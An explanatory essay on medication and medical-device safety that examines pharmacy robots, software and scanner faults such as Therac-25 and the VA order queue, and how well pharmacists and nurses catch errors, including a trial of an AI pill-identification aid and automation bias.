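The overdose doesn't show how often robots pack the wrong thing. Takase, Masumoto and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the safety and efficiency of robotic dispensing systems*, studied how often this happened at a 768-bed hospital in Kobe, Japan. Until February 2021, pharmacists there took medicines from the shelves by hand, and a second pharmacist checked the result. The hospital then introduced three devices on the same day.

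The main one is a storage robot that held 623 of the hospital's 749 oral and topical medicines. It does less by itself than UCSF's robot. It brings the right bin to an opening, and a person takes out the number of items shown on a screen. A camera or a scale then confirms the quantity. A second robot weighs and packs powders. Staff scan barcodes with a handheld device and count by hand for medicines that neither robot holds, such as refrigerated ones.

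The researchers compared six months before the change with two three-month periods afterwards. Pharmacists operated the storage robot in the first period, and support staff with two weeks' training did much of that work in the second. Throughout, one pharmacist checked each prescription at the start and another checked the finished medicines at the end.

| | Before (March–August 2020) | Robots, run by pharmacists (March–May 2021) | Robots, with support staff (June–August 2021) |
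|---|---|---|---|
| Medication orders | 158,548 | 106,611 | 114,111 |
| Errors pharmacists caught before the medicine left | 324 | 58 | 50 |
| Errors that other staff or patients found later | 24 | 5 | 2 |
| All recorded errors per 100,000 orders | 219 | 59 | 46 |
| Errors found later per 100,000 orders | 15 | 5 | 2 |

Recorded errors fell by almost four-fifths, and the most dangerous kinds nearly disappeared. Pharmacists caught 122 cases of the wrong drug or strength before the change, and one in the last period. Before the change, seven medicines had also left the pharmacy as the wrong drug, strength or form. At that rate, nearly ten would have left in the six months afterwards, but nobody reported any.

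The improvement came at once, but the hospital in Kobe needed some months to get used to the machines, and filling prescriptions took longer at first. The median time rose from 60 seconds to 87, then fell back to 61. Pharmacists' share of that time dropped from 60 seconds to 23, so the robots mostly moved work from pharmacists to support staff and machines. Wachter has said it might be wise to avoid hospitals that have just put in a new computer system, because the problems take months or years to sort out.

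The hospital kept its final check, so the fall in recorded errors cannot have come from removing the people who recorded them. But the study had no comparison group, and Takase and colleagues acknowledge that the staff and the medicines changed between periods. The pharmacy was also handling about 44 percent more orders a month by the end. The hospital introduced all three devices together, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the storage robot and how much from the barcodes.

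### If Kobe had dropped the last check

Unlike UCSF, Kobe kept its pharmacists' check, but its figures allow a rough estimate of the error rate without it. In the last period, pharmacists caught 50 of 52 recorded errors, or 96 percent. Without the check, all 52 would have left the pharmacy, a rate of 46 per 100,000 orders. That is 26 times the rate with the check and three times the rate of 15 per 100,000 that the hospital had with no robots and two pharmacists.

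On these figures, a hospital could install excellent robots, remove the last check, and end up with more errors reaching patients than when people did everything by hand. The figure of 26 is unreliable because only two errors got through, and one more would have lowered it to about 18. The threefold comparison with the old process is more reliable because it depends mostly on the larger counts of 52 and 24.

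However, this result assumes that every error that got past the pharmacists was reported, which favours the check. Such an error entered the records only if a nurse, a patient or somebody else noticed and reported it. Suppose people reported just one in ten, both before and after the change. Then the old process let through about 151 errors per 100,000 orders, and the robots without a final check would have let through about 61. Dropping the check would still have made the new process worse, but its error rate would have been well below that of the old one. The old process and the unchecked robots would have had equal error rates if people reported about three in ten. Nobody knows the true share in Kobe.

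Most of the remaining errors seem to have come from the parts of the job that people still did. Of the 50 errors that pharmacists caught in the last period, 32 were wrong quantities and 17 fell into a mixed group that included medicines in a paper bag with the wrong label. Most of the wrong quantities after the change arose with the handheld barcode system, which covered only about 9 percent of orders and left the counting to people. A manager might reasonably have the second pharmacist concentrate on hand-counted medicines and labels, although the evidence for doing so comes from six months in which the robot had no serious fault. That record could end in a day if one of the robot's bins held the wrong drug.

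### When the order is wrong

The Kobe researchers counted an error when staff prepared medicine that did not match the prescription. If a doctor there had mistakenly ordered 38½ tablets of Septra and the pharmacy had supplied them, the order would have counted as a success, and the storage robot's camera and scale would have confirmed the quantity. A robot can therefore have a nearly perfect filling record in a hospital where patients regularly receive the wrong dose.

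At Kobe, a pharmacist looked at each prescription before anyone filled it, and at UCSF, a pharmacist approved each child's order. Some hospitals let software do much of this. *Retrospective review for medication dose errors in pediatric emergency department medication orders* (Todd, Thompson and Russell, 2020) covers a children's emergency department where doctors placed more than 46,000 medication orders in a year. Software automatically verified about 32,000 of them, or 70 percent, without a pharmacist's review. This helps because emergency patients cannot always wait for a pharmacist, but it removes a check on the order, whereas UCSF had removed only a check on the package. Chan's approval shows that a pharmacist can miss even an enormous overdose, but a pharmacist who reviews the order is at least responsible for asking whether the dose makes sense.

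Keeping the pharmacist does not help much if the information he works from is wrong. PSNet also describes a 17-month-old girl who was prescribed twice the right dose because somebody had entered her weight in pounds as kilograms. The pharmacy had probably received the same wrong weight, which made the dose look correct. Her mother found the mistake and reported it. If she had asked for a different medicine instead, the software would have used the same weight and doubled that dose too.

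## When has one fault in a medical system reached many patients?

UCSF's robot correctly packed one bad order, and the mistake affected only one boy, but a mistake in loading a robot can affect many more people.

### The wrong bottle in a pharmacy robot

Many community pharmacies in the United States use robots that keep each medicine in its own container, called a cell, and count tablets from it into a customer's vial. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Safeguarding the filling process using automated dispensing technology* describes a mistake in refilling one of these cells. A pharmacy had squeezed its shelves together while adding new equipment, which left similar-looking bottles of promethazine, an antihistamine, and paroxetine, an antidepressant, side by side. Someone refilling the promethazine cell also poured in several bottles of paroxetine. About a month passed before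 the two drugs turned up together in one prescription. The pharmacy then contacted everyone who might have received the wrong tablets.

In the second case, someone refilling the cell for trazodone, another antidepressant, took two bottles of 500 tablets from the shelf, but one held topiramate, an epilepsy drug from the same manufacturer. Both kinds of tablet were round, white and about the same size, according to Pharmacy Times' *Ensure the Safe Use of Automated Dispensing Technology* (2022). A pharmacist verifying a trazodone prescription noticed two kinds of tablet in the vial, and no patient received the wrong tablets.

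Before refilling a cell, a worker scans the bottle's barcode, and the software confirms that the medicine belongs there. This check can miss a wrong bottle because most systems require only one scan per refill. A worker who needs 500 tablets and has bottles of 100 can scan one bottle and pour in the other four unscanned. The pharmacy in the trazodone case now lets staff add only one bottle at a time.

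A rule that staff must scan every bottle helps only if they follow it. Pharmacy Times' *Robots Can't Beat Risky Practices* (2012) describes a pharmacy that already had this rule. A technician apparently scanned the first bottle but not the second, which held a different drug. The patient discovered that the two drugs had been mixed.

The pharmacist's check may not explain the whole difference between an error that lasted a month and one that reached no patients. American pharmacists normally verify prescriptions before they go out, so the first pharmacy may have had the same check and missed the paroxetine for weeks. In its account, the institute doesn't say whether the first pharmacy had this check, or give the number of patients.

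The pharmacist who caught the topiramate also had some luck. The 1,000 tablets, half of them wrong, were enough for about 33 prescriptions of 30 tablets. If the two kinds mixed well, nearly every vial would contain both, and she could spot the error by comparing them. If they stayed in layers, about 16 vials would contain only topiramate, and she would have had to know what trazodone looks like to spot the error.

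A loading mistake does at least end when the wrong tablets run out. A wrong setting has no such limit.

### A scanner setting at Cedars-Sinai

In February 2008, Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles began using a new protocol for CT scans that show blood flow in the brain, which help doctors diagnose strokes. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Safety Investigation of CT Brain Perfusion Scans* (2009) reported that over the next 18 months, 206 patients received about eight times the expected dose of radiation, 3 to 4 gray to the head instead of 0.5. *When patients receive too much radiation from CT scans by mistake* (Phend, 2009) reported that the hospital had made an error in resetting the machine for the new protocol, which it blamed on a misunderstanding about a default setting.

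In August 2009 a patient complained of patchy hair loss. CT scans don't commonly cause that, so the hospital investigated the equipment, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Diagnostic Imaging reports that 80 patients lost hair, but it gives the total as 260, which looks like a slip for 206. If 80 is right, about one patient a week was losing hair. Many had probably gone home before their hair fell out, and had no reason to connect it with a scan.

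Hospital staff still operated the scanner, so the process was not fully automated. If they had a 2 percent chance of spotting the high dose at each scan, independently of earlier scans, an average of 49 patients would have been scanned before anyone noticed, and the chance of missing all 206 would have been under 2 percent. So either staff were hardly looking at the dose, or they had got used to seeing the same number at every scan.

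The FDA's *Safety Investigation of CT Brain Perfusion Scans* (2010) reported that the agency knew of about 385 overexposed patients at six hospitals by October 2010. The scanners, made by GE and Toshiba, did not overexpose patients when hospitals followed the manufacturers' specifications. The FDA told hospitals to check the scanner's display before every scan, and suggested a dose above which a physicist and a radiologist should review the case. It also warned that overdoses too small to cause hair loss or red skin might go unreported. A twofold overdose might never have been found, since even an eightfold one took 18 months to find.

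### A heart-risk score in English general practices

A fault of this less visible kind affected English general practices for about seven years. Their doctors use a calculator called QRISK2 to estimate a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years, and to decide whether to offer a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The software company TPP had built QRISK2 into its records system, SystmOne, so that the patient's details could be entered automatically from their file. But the calculator and the records used different codes for medical information, and TPP made mistakes matching them. Some codes were missing. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports that TPP confirmed the errors had affected 260,000 to 270,000 patients, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices.

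TPP found the errors in April 2016, and scores since 2009 may have been wrong, according to *Advice from NHS to practices affected by QRISK2 IT error*, a letter to doctors from David Geddes of the health service. Doctors who cleared the form and typed in the details themselves got the right score, as did anyone who used the online calculator. Any practice could therefore have run an independent check in a few minutes, but none had much reason to, since a hundred patients over seven years is little more than one a month.

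Doctors saw the scores, but a small error is hard to notice because 9 percent looks as plausible as 11 percent. National guidance recommends considering statins above a threshold, which was 20 percent until 2014 and 10 percent afterwards. A small error can therefore change the advice to patients near the threshold, but not to others.

The MHRA (2016), Britain's regulator of medicines and medical devices, judged the overall risk low, and early tests found that the average gap between old and new scores was fairly small. TPP expected only a handful of patients to need to see their doctor again. Grant Ingrams, a doctors' representative, told the magazine Pulse that a patient with a falsely low score might since have had a stroke, and one with a falsely high score might have suffered side effects from a statin.

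Correcting the scores could not fully undo the error. Some patients were taking statins because their old score was above 10 percent, but their corrected score was below it. The drug might have lowered their cholesterol enough to bring the score down, so nobody could say what their risk would have been without treatment. Geddes advised doctors to explain this and let the patients choose whether to stop.

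The calculator error reached over a thousand times as many people as the scanner setting, but it probably did not harm most of them. The number of errors is a poor measure of damage when individual errors differ so much in size.

### Orders that nobody received

In October 2020, the US Department of Veterans Affairs switched its hospital in Spokane, Washington, to an electronic record system from Cerner, now part of Oracle. Doctors ordering a scan or an appointment chose a location from a list that included places not set up to receive the order. If they chose one of those, the software showed that the order had gone through but, instead of delivering it, put it in a file called the unknown queue, which hospital staff did not know existed. The department found the fault within days, but by June 2021 more than 11,000 orders had gone to the queue, according to VA OIG's *The New Electronic Health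 Record's Unknown Queue* (2022), a report by the department's inspector general.

Patients noticed first, when they asked about scans that nobody had scheduled. Four days after the launch, a radiology technician reported the lost orders, and the next day Cerner's service desk found more than 2,000 of them. Many were from the changeover, when staff had to copy old orders into the new system by hand.

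The software kept accepting the wrong locations, and roughly 9,000 of the 11,000 orders went astray after Cerner's staff had found the queue. Staff worked through Cerner's lists of lost orders, cancelling and re-entering each one. Cerner removed the unmatched locations in September 2021 and added a warning for doctors in February 2022, more than 15 months after the technician's report.

Even then the problem continued. In June 2022 the official in charge of the programme told inspectors that the queue held 28 orders on average, but the inspectors had found 522 in it that morning.

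Department staff reviewed 1,286 cases and found 149 in which the lost orders had harmed patients, two of them seriously. One was a homeless veteran at risk of suicide whose psychiatrist had ordered another appointment in four weeks, which nobody scheduled. Six weeks after the first visit, the veteran called a crisis line with a plan to use a razor, and a hospital admitted the patient that day.

The department's deputy secretary disputed parts of the report, arguing that 77 percent of the lost orders were for radiology and should not count as unfilled, and that data-entry mistakes were the main reason orders went unfilled. The inspectors replied that staff had to deal with all of those radiology orders, and that the software showed doctors a success message when an order had failed. The second point is stronger, because a doctor who sees that message has no reason to correct the order.

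The old record system did not let a doctor sign an invalid order. The new one did, so the hospital lost an automatic check and needed a person to watch the queue instead, as Cerner said its other customers did. Nobody told the staff who would have to do this. Cerner later produced a document saying that a department leader had approved the queue in January 2020. When speaking to the inspectors, that leader denied knowing about the queue before the launch.

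### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave massive overdoses to six people in the United States and Canada between June 1985 and January 1987. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had installed only 11 of them. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate protective circuits and mechanical locks that kept the beam off when something was out of place. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) explains that AECL left out many of these safeguards in the Therac-25 and relied on software.

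The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam about 100 times stronger, which passed through a metal target and filter before it reached the patient. In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, went back to correct it, and quickly confirmed the other entries. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and could miss a correction made during that time. The beam could then come on at X-ray strength with no filter in its path.

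The screen displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and a dose far below the prescription. The operator was used to harmless interruptions, so she pressed the key to proceed, which delivered a second burst. Another clinic reported about 40 low-dose warnings on some days. The patient was alone in a shielded room, with the video monitor unplugged and the intercom broken, and the second burst hit him as he was getting up to find help. Simulations later suggested that he had received roughly a hundred times the prescribed dose. He died five months after the accident.

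Patients knew at once that something was wrong, but the people they told did not believe the machine could have hurt them. The first, in Marietta, Georgia, told the technician "You burned me", and the technician replied that this was impossible. After a second injury, in Ontario, AECL blamed a switch, changed it and told hospitals that safety had improved at least 100,000-fold. A hospital in Yakima, Washington, relied on that assurance when one of its patients developed strange burns. AECL wrote back that the machine could not have caused them and that there had apparently been no similar cases.

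AECL's engineers tested the Tyler machine for a day without reproducing the fault, and the hospital put it back into service. That week it gave another patient a fatal overdose. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then had the operator repeat her keystrokes with him until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. It happened only if they typed fast, and an AECL engineer said he could not reproduce it until Hager explained this. By then, ten months had passed since the first overdose. Only the two Tyler overdoses can confidently be attributed to the editing bug, although Leveson and Turner think software probably caused the one in Ontario as well.

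The Therac-20 had the same bug as the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, one blew fuses whenever a new class of students started practising on it, sometimes three times a week. The physicist Frank Borger found that the students' unusual ways of editing the screen triggered the bug. No patient was in danger, because protective circuits kept the beam off. Of these cases, this comes closest to a controlled comparison, since the same bug and similar typing killed patients on the Therac-25, which lacked independent safeguards, but only blew fuses on the Therac-20. However, it doesn't show the effect of removing human checks, because the missing safeguards were circuits and the Therac-25 always had a human operator.

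The Therac-25's good record had also been misleading. The Tyler hospital had treated more than 500 patients with it over two years before the first accident there. An AECL safety analysis put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justifying the figure, and apparently left out software errors. In 1987 the company announced a separate circuit to stop the beam after a single dangerous pulse. Leveson and Turner describe it as protection against a wide range of hardware and software faults, so it could work even if nobody had found the particular bug.

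### What had happened to the human check?

| Fault | Reach | Time to detection | Who noticed | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paroxetine in the promethazine cell | Number not reported | About a month | Not reported | Unclear |
| Topiramate in the trazodone cell | No patients | Before any reached a patient | A pharmacist | Present and worked |
| Cedars-Sinai scanner setting | 206 patients | 18 months | A patient who lost hair | Present and failed |
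| QRISK2 code matching | 260,000–270,000 patients | About 7 years | The software company | Present, but the error looked plausible |
| Veterans Affairs order queue | Over 11,000 orders, 149 cases of harm | 4 days | Patients, then a technician | Nobody watched the queue |
| Therac-25 software | 6 patients | 10 months from the first overdose | Patients, then a hospital physicist | Present and failed; hardware safeguards removed |

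None of these is a clear case of a fault getting through after someone removed a human check. They show how far a shared fault can spread, but most of these faults spread while people were working alongside the machine. The people who caught them usually had something to compare with the machine's output, such as the look of a tablet or a scan that never happened. The operator in Tyler had only the screen, which displayed too low a dose.

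These are also only the cases that came to light. Leveson and Turner cite a US government study from the 1980s which found that the regulator knew of less than 1 percent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions involving medical devices in hospitals. Faults that patients cannot feel are probably recorded even less often.

### Diabetes tests and glucose sensors

At least 55,000 people in England need new blood tests because laboratory machines gave inaccurate results, according to the BBC's *Error leaves 55,000 diabetes patients needing new tests*. Sixteen hospital trusts used the machines, which are made by Trinity Biotech and measure average blood sugar. Some read too high, so doctors diagnosed diabetes in people who did not have it. The regulator, the MHRA, first heard of problems in April 2024. It warned of wrong diagnoses in July 2025 in *Trinity Biotech Premier Hb9210™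 HbA1c Analyser*. A hospital in Norwich was later reviewing possible errors up to November 2025, according to NNUH's *Important Information*.

Treatment can hide this sort of error. Vicky Davies, from Hull, took the maximum dose of the diabetes drug metformin for four months after a wrong diagnosis. When a new test found that she was not diabetic, she assumed the drug had worked. A repeat test would normally be a good check, but here a healthy result could mean either that the treatment had worked or that the diagnosis had been wrong. NHS England considers the risk of harm low, partly because doctors usually offer advice on diet and exercise before prescribing medicine.

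Another recent case involved a product designed to replace a human check. Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors, worn on the skin, measure glucose continuously so that people with diabetes can decide on treatment without testing their blood each time. Some sensors gave falsely low readings, which could lead people to eat too much sugar or skip insulin. Abbott (2025) found the fault through internal testing and traced it to one production line. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the fault affected about 3 million sensors, and that about half of them had been used or had expired by the time Abbott issued its warning.

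By January 7, 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. That is about one reported serious injury per 1,700 sensors used or expired. A report does not prove that the sensor caused the injury, and some injuries will have gone unreported.

An independent blood test before every decision would have caught many of the false readings. But few people would test often enough to match a device that measures all day and sounds an alarm at night, and going back to blood tests alone would also be dangerous. Abbott advises patients to test their blood when the reading does not match their symptoms or expectations, but somebody who feels well and sees a slightly low number may have no reason to do so.

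## How many errors do human checkers catch, and why do they miss the rest?

In most of the cases so far, someone could have noticed the fault but did not. In tests with planted errors, pharmacists checking tablets have caught roughly 80 to 95 percent of the wrong ones. Pairs of nurses or doctors have done worse, and studies on real wards have had conflicting results on whether a check by a second nurse prevents errors at all.

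### Thirty pharmacists and 6,000 mock prescriptions

Lester, Rowell and colleagues at the University of Michigan (2025) gave 30 American pharmacists 200 mock prescriptions each to check on a computer (*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*). The screen showed a reference photograph of the right medicine next to a photograph of the inside of a filled vial, and the pharmacist accepted or rejected the vial. The photographs came from a mail-order pharmacy whose robot photographs each vial before capping it. In every 100 vials, 24 were misfills, meaning they held the wrong medicine or strength.

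The pharmacists checked 100 of the vials without help. For the other 100, they also saw advice from an AI model that identifies tablets from photographs. Half of the pharmacists saw only whether the tablet's imprint, colour, shape and score line matched the prescription, while the other half also saw a chart of how certain the model was. The model normally identifies 98.5 percent of tablets correctly, so the pharmacists would have seen very few mistakes. The researchers therefore added images that it got wrong, lowering its accuracy to 79 percent. In each block of 100, the model wrongly flagged 16 of the 76 correct vials and wrongly approved 2 of the 24 misfills.

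Working alone, the pharmacists rejected 81.2 percent of misfills. At that rate, dropping the check would let about five times as many misfills through. Of the misfills the model flagged, the pharmacists rejected 91.8 percent when they saw only its advice and 96.1 percent when they also saw its uncertainty. Of the misfills it approved, they rejected 76.7 percent and 83.3 percent, respectively.

These last two figures are uncertain because each pharmacist saw only two misfills that the model had approved, so the figures stand for 23 and 25 correct decisions out of 30. The difference between 81.2 and 76.7 percent also doesn't show that bad advice lowered the catch rate, because the pharmacists saw different pictures when they worked alone, and the tablets that fooled the model may have been hard for people too. Lester, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Performance evaluation of a prescription medication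 image classification model*, examined the mistakes of an earlier version of the model and found that two-thirds were between tablets of the same colour and shape. For example, two strengths of the antidepressant paroxetine are both round and blue, and differ only in size and in whether the imprint reads N3 or N4.

The 2021 paper also cites an earlier simulation in which unaided people caught 88 to 94 percent of misfills. The 81 percent figure may therefore be low for pharmacists, or the Michigan pictures may have been harder.

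### What the pharmacist added to the machine

The trial's figures can be combined to show how each arrangement would do on the same mixture of vials. With plain advice, the pharmacists' overall catch rate was:

(22 × 0.918 + 2 × 0.767) ÷ 24 = 0.905

| Who decided | Misfills rejected | Correct vials rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist alone | 81.2% | 5.4% |
| AI model alone, at its lowered accuracy | 91.7% | 21.1% |
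| Pharmacist with plain advice | 90.5% | 4.6% |
| Pharmacist who also saw the uncertainty | 95.0% | 7.6% |

With plain advice, the pharmacists caught slightly fewer misfills than the model would have caught without them, though the gap is too small to mean much with 15 pharmacists in each group. They helped mainly by overruling false alarms. The model alone would have sent back more than a fifth of the correct vials, and the pharmacists cut that to less than a twentieth.

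Two separate judgements might have caught more misfills than the trial's arrangement, in which the pharmacist saw the model's advice before making the only decision. Suppose the pharmacy stopped a vial whenever either the model or a pharmacist who had not seen its advice flagged it. If their misses were independent, only 1.6 percent of misfills (0.188 × 0.083) would get past both. The share would be higher if people and the model confuse the same look-alike tablets. This arrangement would also send back a quarter of correct vials at the model's lowered accuracy, or about 7 percent at its normal accuracy.

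The model can also repeat one mistake many times. In the 2021 evaluation, the earlier version identified amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug, as the gout drug allopurinol in 21 of 31 images. If somebody loaded amiodarone into a robot's allopurinol slot, that model would approve about two-thirds of the wrong vials. The pharmacist would then get the same bad advice all day, and two approved misfills per pharmacist are too few for us to learn much about how pharmacists would respond to that.

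### Does a second nurse help?

Many hospitals require a double check for dangerous medicines, with a second nurse verifying what the first has prepared. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* (Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer, 2018) cites an older study in which nurses made 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with a second checker and 2.98 without one.

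If the first nurse was equally careful in both cases, the second caught about 29 percent of the errors. That is far below the pharmacists' rate. Because errors were already rare, the second nurse prevented only one error for every 1,160 medicines. If each check took a minute, the hospital would use about 19 hours of a second nurse's time to prevent each error. The researchers doubted that so small an effect mattered clinically. It might still matter for chemotherapy, where one error can kill, but much less for paracetamol.

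A 2020 review by Koyama and colleagues found too little evidence to say that double checking reduces errors or harm. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that only three of the studies in that review were of good quality. One found fewer errors with double checks, one found no difference, and the third measured only whether nurses did the checks.

Studies that compare wards or hospitals are hard to interpret because the places that check more may differ in other ways. *Medical error in neonatal units* surveyed 89 Italian units for newborn babies. Units that double-checked only high-risk drugs during preparation had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked every drug. But units with no second check did not differ clearly from those that double-checked every drug. Checking some drugs is unlikely to be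 worse than checking none. Perhaps units that had already had trouble with dangerous drugs introduced checks for them, or became better at recording errors.

For *Opioid Room of Horrors* (2025), Hannou, Nicorici and colleagues ran a simulation at Lausanne University Hospital. They asked 86 pairs of staff to prepare morphine for a mannequin, and planted four errors copied from real incidents on the hospital's geriatric wards. Sixty-three percent of pairs noticed that the bottle had expired, and 60 percent noticed that the name on the wristband did not match the record. Fifty-five percent noticed that the cabinet did not hold the prescribed strength and form, and 55 percent noticed a recorded opioid allergy.

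These pairs were in a training session on safe drug administration, with two assessors watching. The researchers scored seven parts of the double check, such as speaking aloud and checking the patient's identity, and the median pair did only one. Nearly half checked the dose, but only 9 percent checked whether the drug should be given by mouth or by injection. The nurses and assistants were better at spotting the expired bottle, while the doctors were better at spotting the allergy, which 75 percent of their pairs noticed, compared with 47 percent of the other pairs. A hospital may therefore catch more errors if a nurse's work is checked by someone with different training rather than by another nurse, although only 24 of the pairs were doctors.

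### When the second person already knows the answer

A double check is independent if the second person repeats the whole check, starting from the order and the medicine. Often, though, the first nurse holds up a syringe and says, "Three milligrams of morphine, all right?" Researchers call this a primed check, because the second nurse hears the expected answer before looking.

A fatal overdose described by AHRQ PSNet shows the difference between confirming a colleague's calculation and working out the dose independently. A nurse misread an order for 800 mg of an anti-seizure drug as 8,000 mg and gave the patient ten times the intended dose. The drug came in vials of 250 mg in 1 ml, so the right volume was 3.2 ml. If she had asked a colleague whether 32 ml was correct for 8,000 mg, the colleague could have calculated correctly and agreed. A colleague who read the order and calculated the volume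 independently would have got 3.2 ml, and the two would have had to find out why their answers differed.

Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses give medicines on Australian children's wards for a study published in 2021. The nurses nearly always did the required double checks, so an audit of signatures would have shown almost perfect compliance, but the two nurses hardly ever checked independently. Double checks that were not independent did not reduce errors compared with single checks.

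A signature may not mean that anyone checked. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* (Eze, Marufu and colleagues, 2025) includes a study of three South African intensive care units where observers watched nurses prepare antibiotic infusions. Nurses took the label away from the bedside and asked a colleague to sign it. The colleague signed without seeing the vial, the chart or the patient, so even a careful person could not have caught an error.

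The older findings on double checking are therefore weaker evidence about independent checks than they seem. Zhao and colleagues point out that studies often counted a check as done when somebody had documented it. If most of those checks were primed, we would expect a weak average effect, and independent checks might work much better. Nobody has shown that they do on a busy ward, partly because nurses there so rarely do them.

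### Errors that hardly ever happen

The Michigan pharmacists encountered 48 misfills in about an hour. A study cited in the 2021 paper found that staff in real community pharmacies get the drug, strength or label wrong on about one prescription in 400. At that rate, an average American community pharmacy, which fills about 1,215 prescriptions a week, would make about three such errors in that time, so its pharmacists have much less reason to stay alert.

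The trial also kept its participants alert by giving them feedback that ordinary work doesn't. After each vial they checked with the model's help, they learned whether they had decided correctly, according to another paper on the same trial, *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025). In a shop, a pharmacist who misses a misfill usually hears about it only if the patient notices, so she can't tell from experience whether she catches 95 percent of errors or 50.

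People who monitor machines face the same problem, because a good machine rarely fails. *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), cites a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh in which half of the participants detected none of the failures that the researchers had introduced. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a machine's errors when the machine has generally been reliable, they have several other things to do, and their shift is nearly over.

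Because checkers pay less attention when errors are rare, improving a machine can make its checker worse. Suppose a robot fills 1 percent of vials wrongly and a pharmacist catches 80 percent of those errors, so 0.2 percent of vials reach patients with an error. A better robot fills only 0.25 percent wrongly, but the pharmacist, who now sees far fewer errors, catches only half of them, so 0.125 percent reach patients. The robot's errors have fallen by 75 percent, but the errors reaching patients have fallen by only about 38 percent. Patients would be worse off than before only if the pharmacist's catch rate fell below 20 percent.

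### The nurse who saw the difference

Checkers may fail to notice an error because their attention fades, but automation bias can also lead a checker who does notice one to side with the machine. *Understanding Human Over-reliance on Technology* (2016), by the medication-safety organisation ISMP Canada, analyses a case in which a nurse did this.

An elderly patient came to hospital after having seizures for the first time. The doctor handwrote an order for 300 mg of the epilepsy drug phenytoin, using its brand name, Dilantin. A pharmacy worker typed "dil" into the computer to bring up a list of medicines and was then interrupted. Returning to the list, the worker chose diltiazem, a drug that lowers blood pressure and slows the heart, which was also listed at 300 mg.

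A nurse on the ward had copied the order correctly onto the patient's medication chart, and a nurse had checked the copy against the original and signed it. That evening another nurse went to the dispensing cabinet, saw that its screen did not match the chart, assumed the screen was right, and gave the patient the diltiazem. By the next morning the patient's blood pressure and heart rate were dangerously low, and staff found the mistake.

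The nurse compared the screen with the ward's independent handwritten record, but the check failed when the nurse had to decide which to believe. The screen may have looked more authoritative than the handwriting, but its contents came from a pharmacy worker who had lost their place in a list. If the order had stated what the drug was for, the nurse could have settled the question, since diltiazem does not treat seizures. A call to the doctor would also have settled it.

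Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP Canada* (2016) describes a doctor who seldom ordered insulin and mistook "U-100" in a patient's notes, the strength of the solution, for a dose of 100 units. The amount surprised the nurse, but the wristband, barcode and electronic chart all matched, so she injected it. Still uneasy a few minutes later, she looked up the patient's records, found that his usual dose was 10 units, and gave him glucose in time to prevent serious harm. Like the nurse at UCSF with the 38½ tablets, she treated three matching records as confirmation, although all of them repeated one doctor's order.

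### How often people follow bad advice

Experiments give some idea of how often automation bias happens. ISMP cites a review by Goddard and colleagues in which clinicians abandoned their own correct decisions for wrong computer advice in 6 to 11 percent of cases. In a later study by the same researchers, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent. On both figures, most clinicians kept to their own view most of the time.

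The rate can be higher when people see the machine's answer before forming their own view. *Black Box Warning*, an article about using chatbots in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Doctors accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and a tenth of the patients got unnecessary drugs as a result. The article also cites the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other evidence or think hard about the evidence they have.

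The Michigan trial partly tests that idea, because its software tracked the pharmacists' eyes. If the advice had stopped them from looking for themselves, they should have glanced at the tablets less often. Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, found that 19 to 26 percent of the pharmacists' glances went to the AI display, but that they looked at the picture of the filled vial as often as before. They also looked at the pictures for longer when the advice was wrong. So they were still checking the tablets themselves. They may still have read an ambiguous imprint the way the model read it, which eye tracking cannot detect. The model was also wrong a fifth of the time, which gave them good reason to keep looking.

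Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of this research, which ISMP also cites, found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals.

### Warnings that are usually wrong

A machine that objects too often causes alert fatigue, and even a very accurate one can do so if errors are rare.

Suppose a pharmacy uses the Michigan model, at its normal accuracy of 98.5 percent, to check 100,000 vials. If one vial in 400 is a misfill, there will be 250 misfills. If the model is equally accurate on right and wrong vials, it will flag 246 of them. It will also flag 1.5 percent of the 99,750 correct vials, or 1,496 false alarms, so about one warning in seven will be real. Because the pharmacist will usually be right to dismiss a warning, the next one will be harder to take seriously.

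In the trial, 22 of the model's 38 warnings in each block were real. With plain advice, the pharmacists dismissed 81 percent of the false warnings and 8 percent of the real ones. That is a respectable performance, but most of the warnings they saw were real. If only one in seven were, they would probably dismiss a larger share of the real ones, though we can't tell from the trial how much larger. Kim, Marshall and colleagues found that the pharmacists lost more trust in the model after a mistake than they gained after a correct answer, which suggests that false alarms would make them lose patience fairly quickly.

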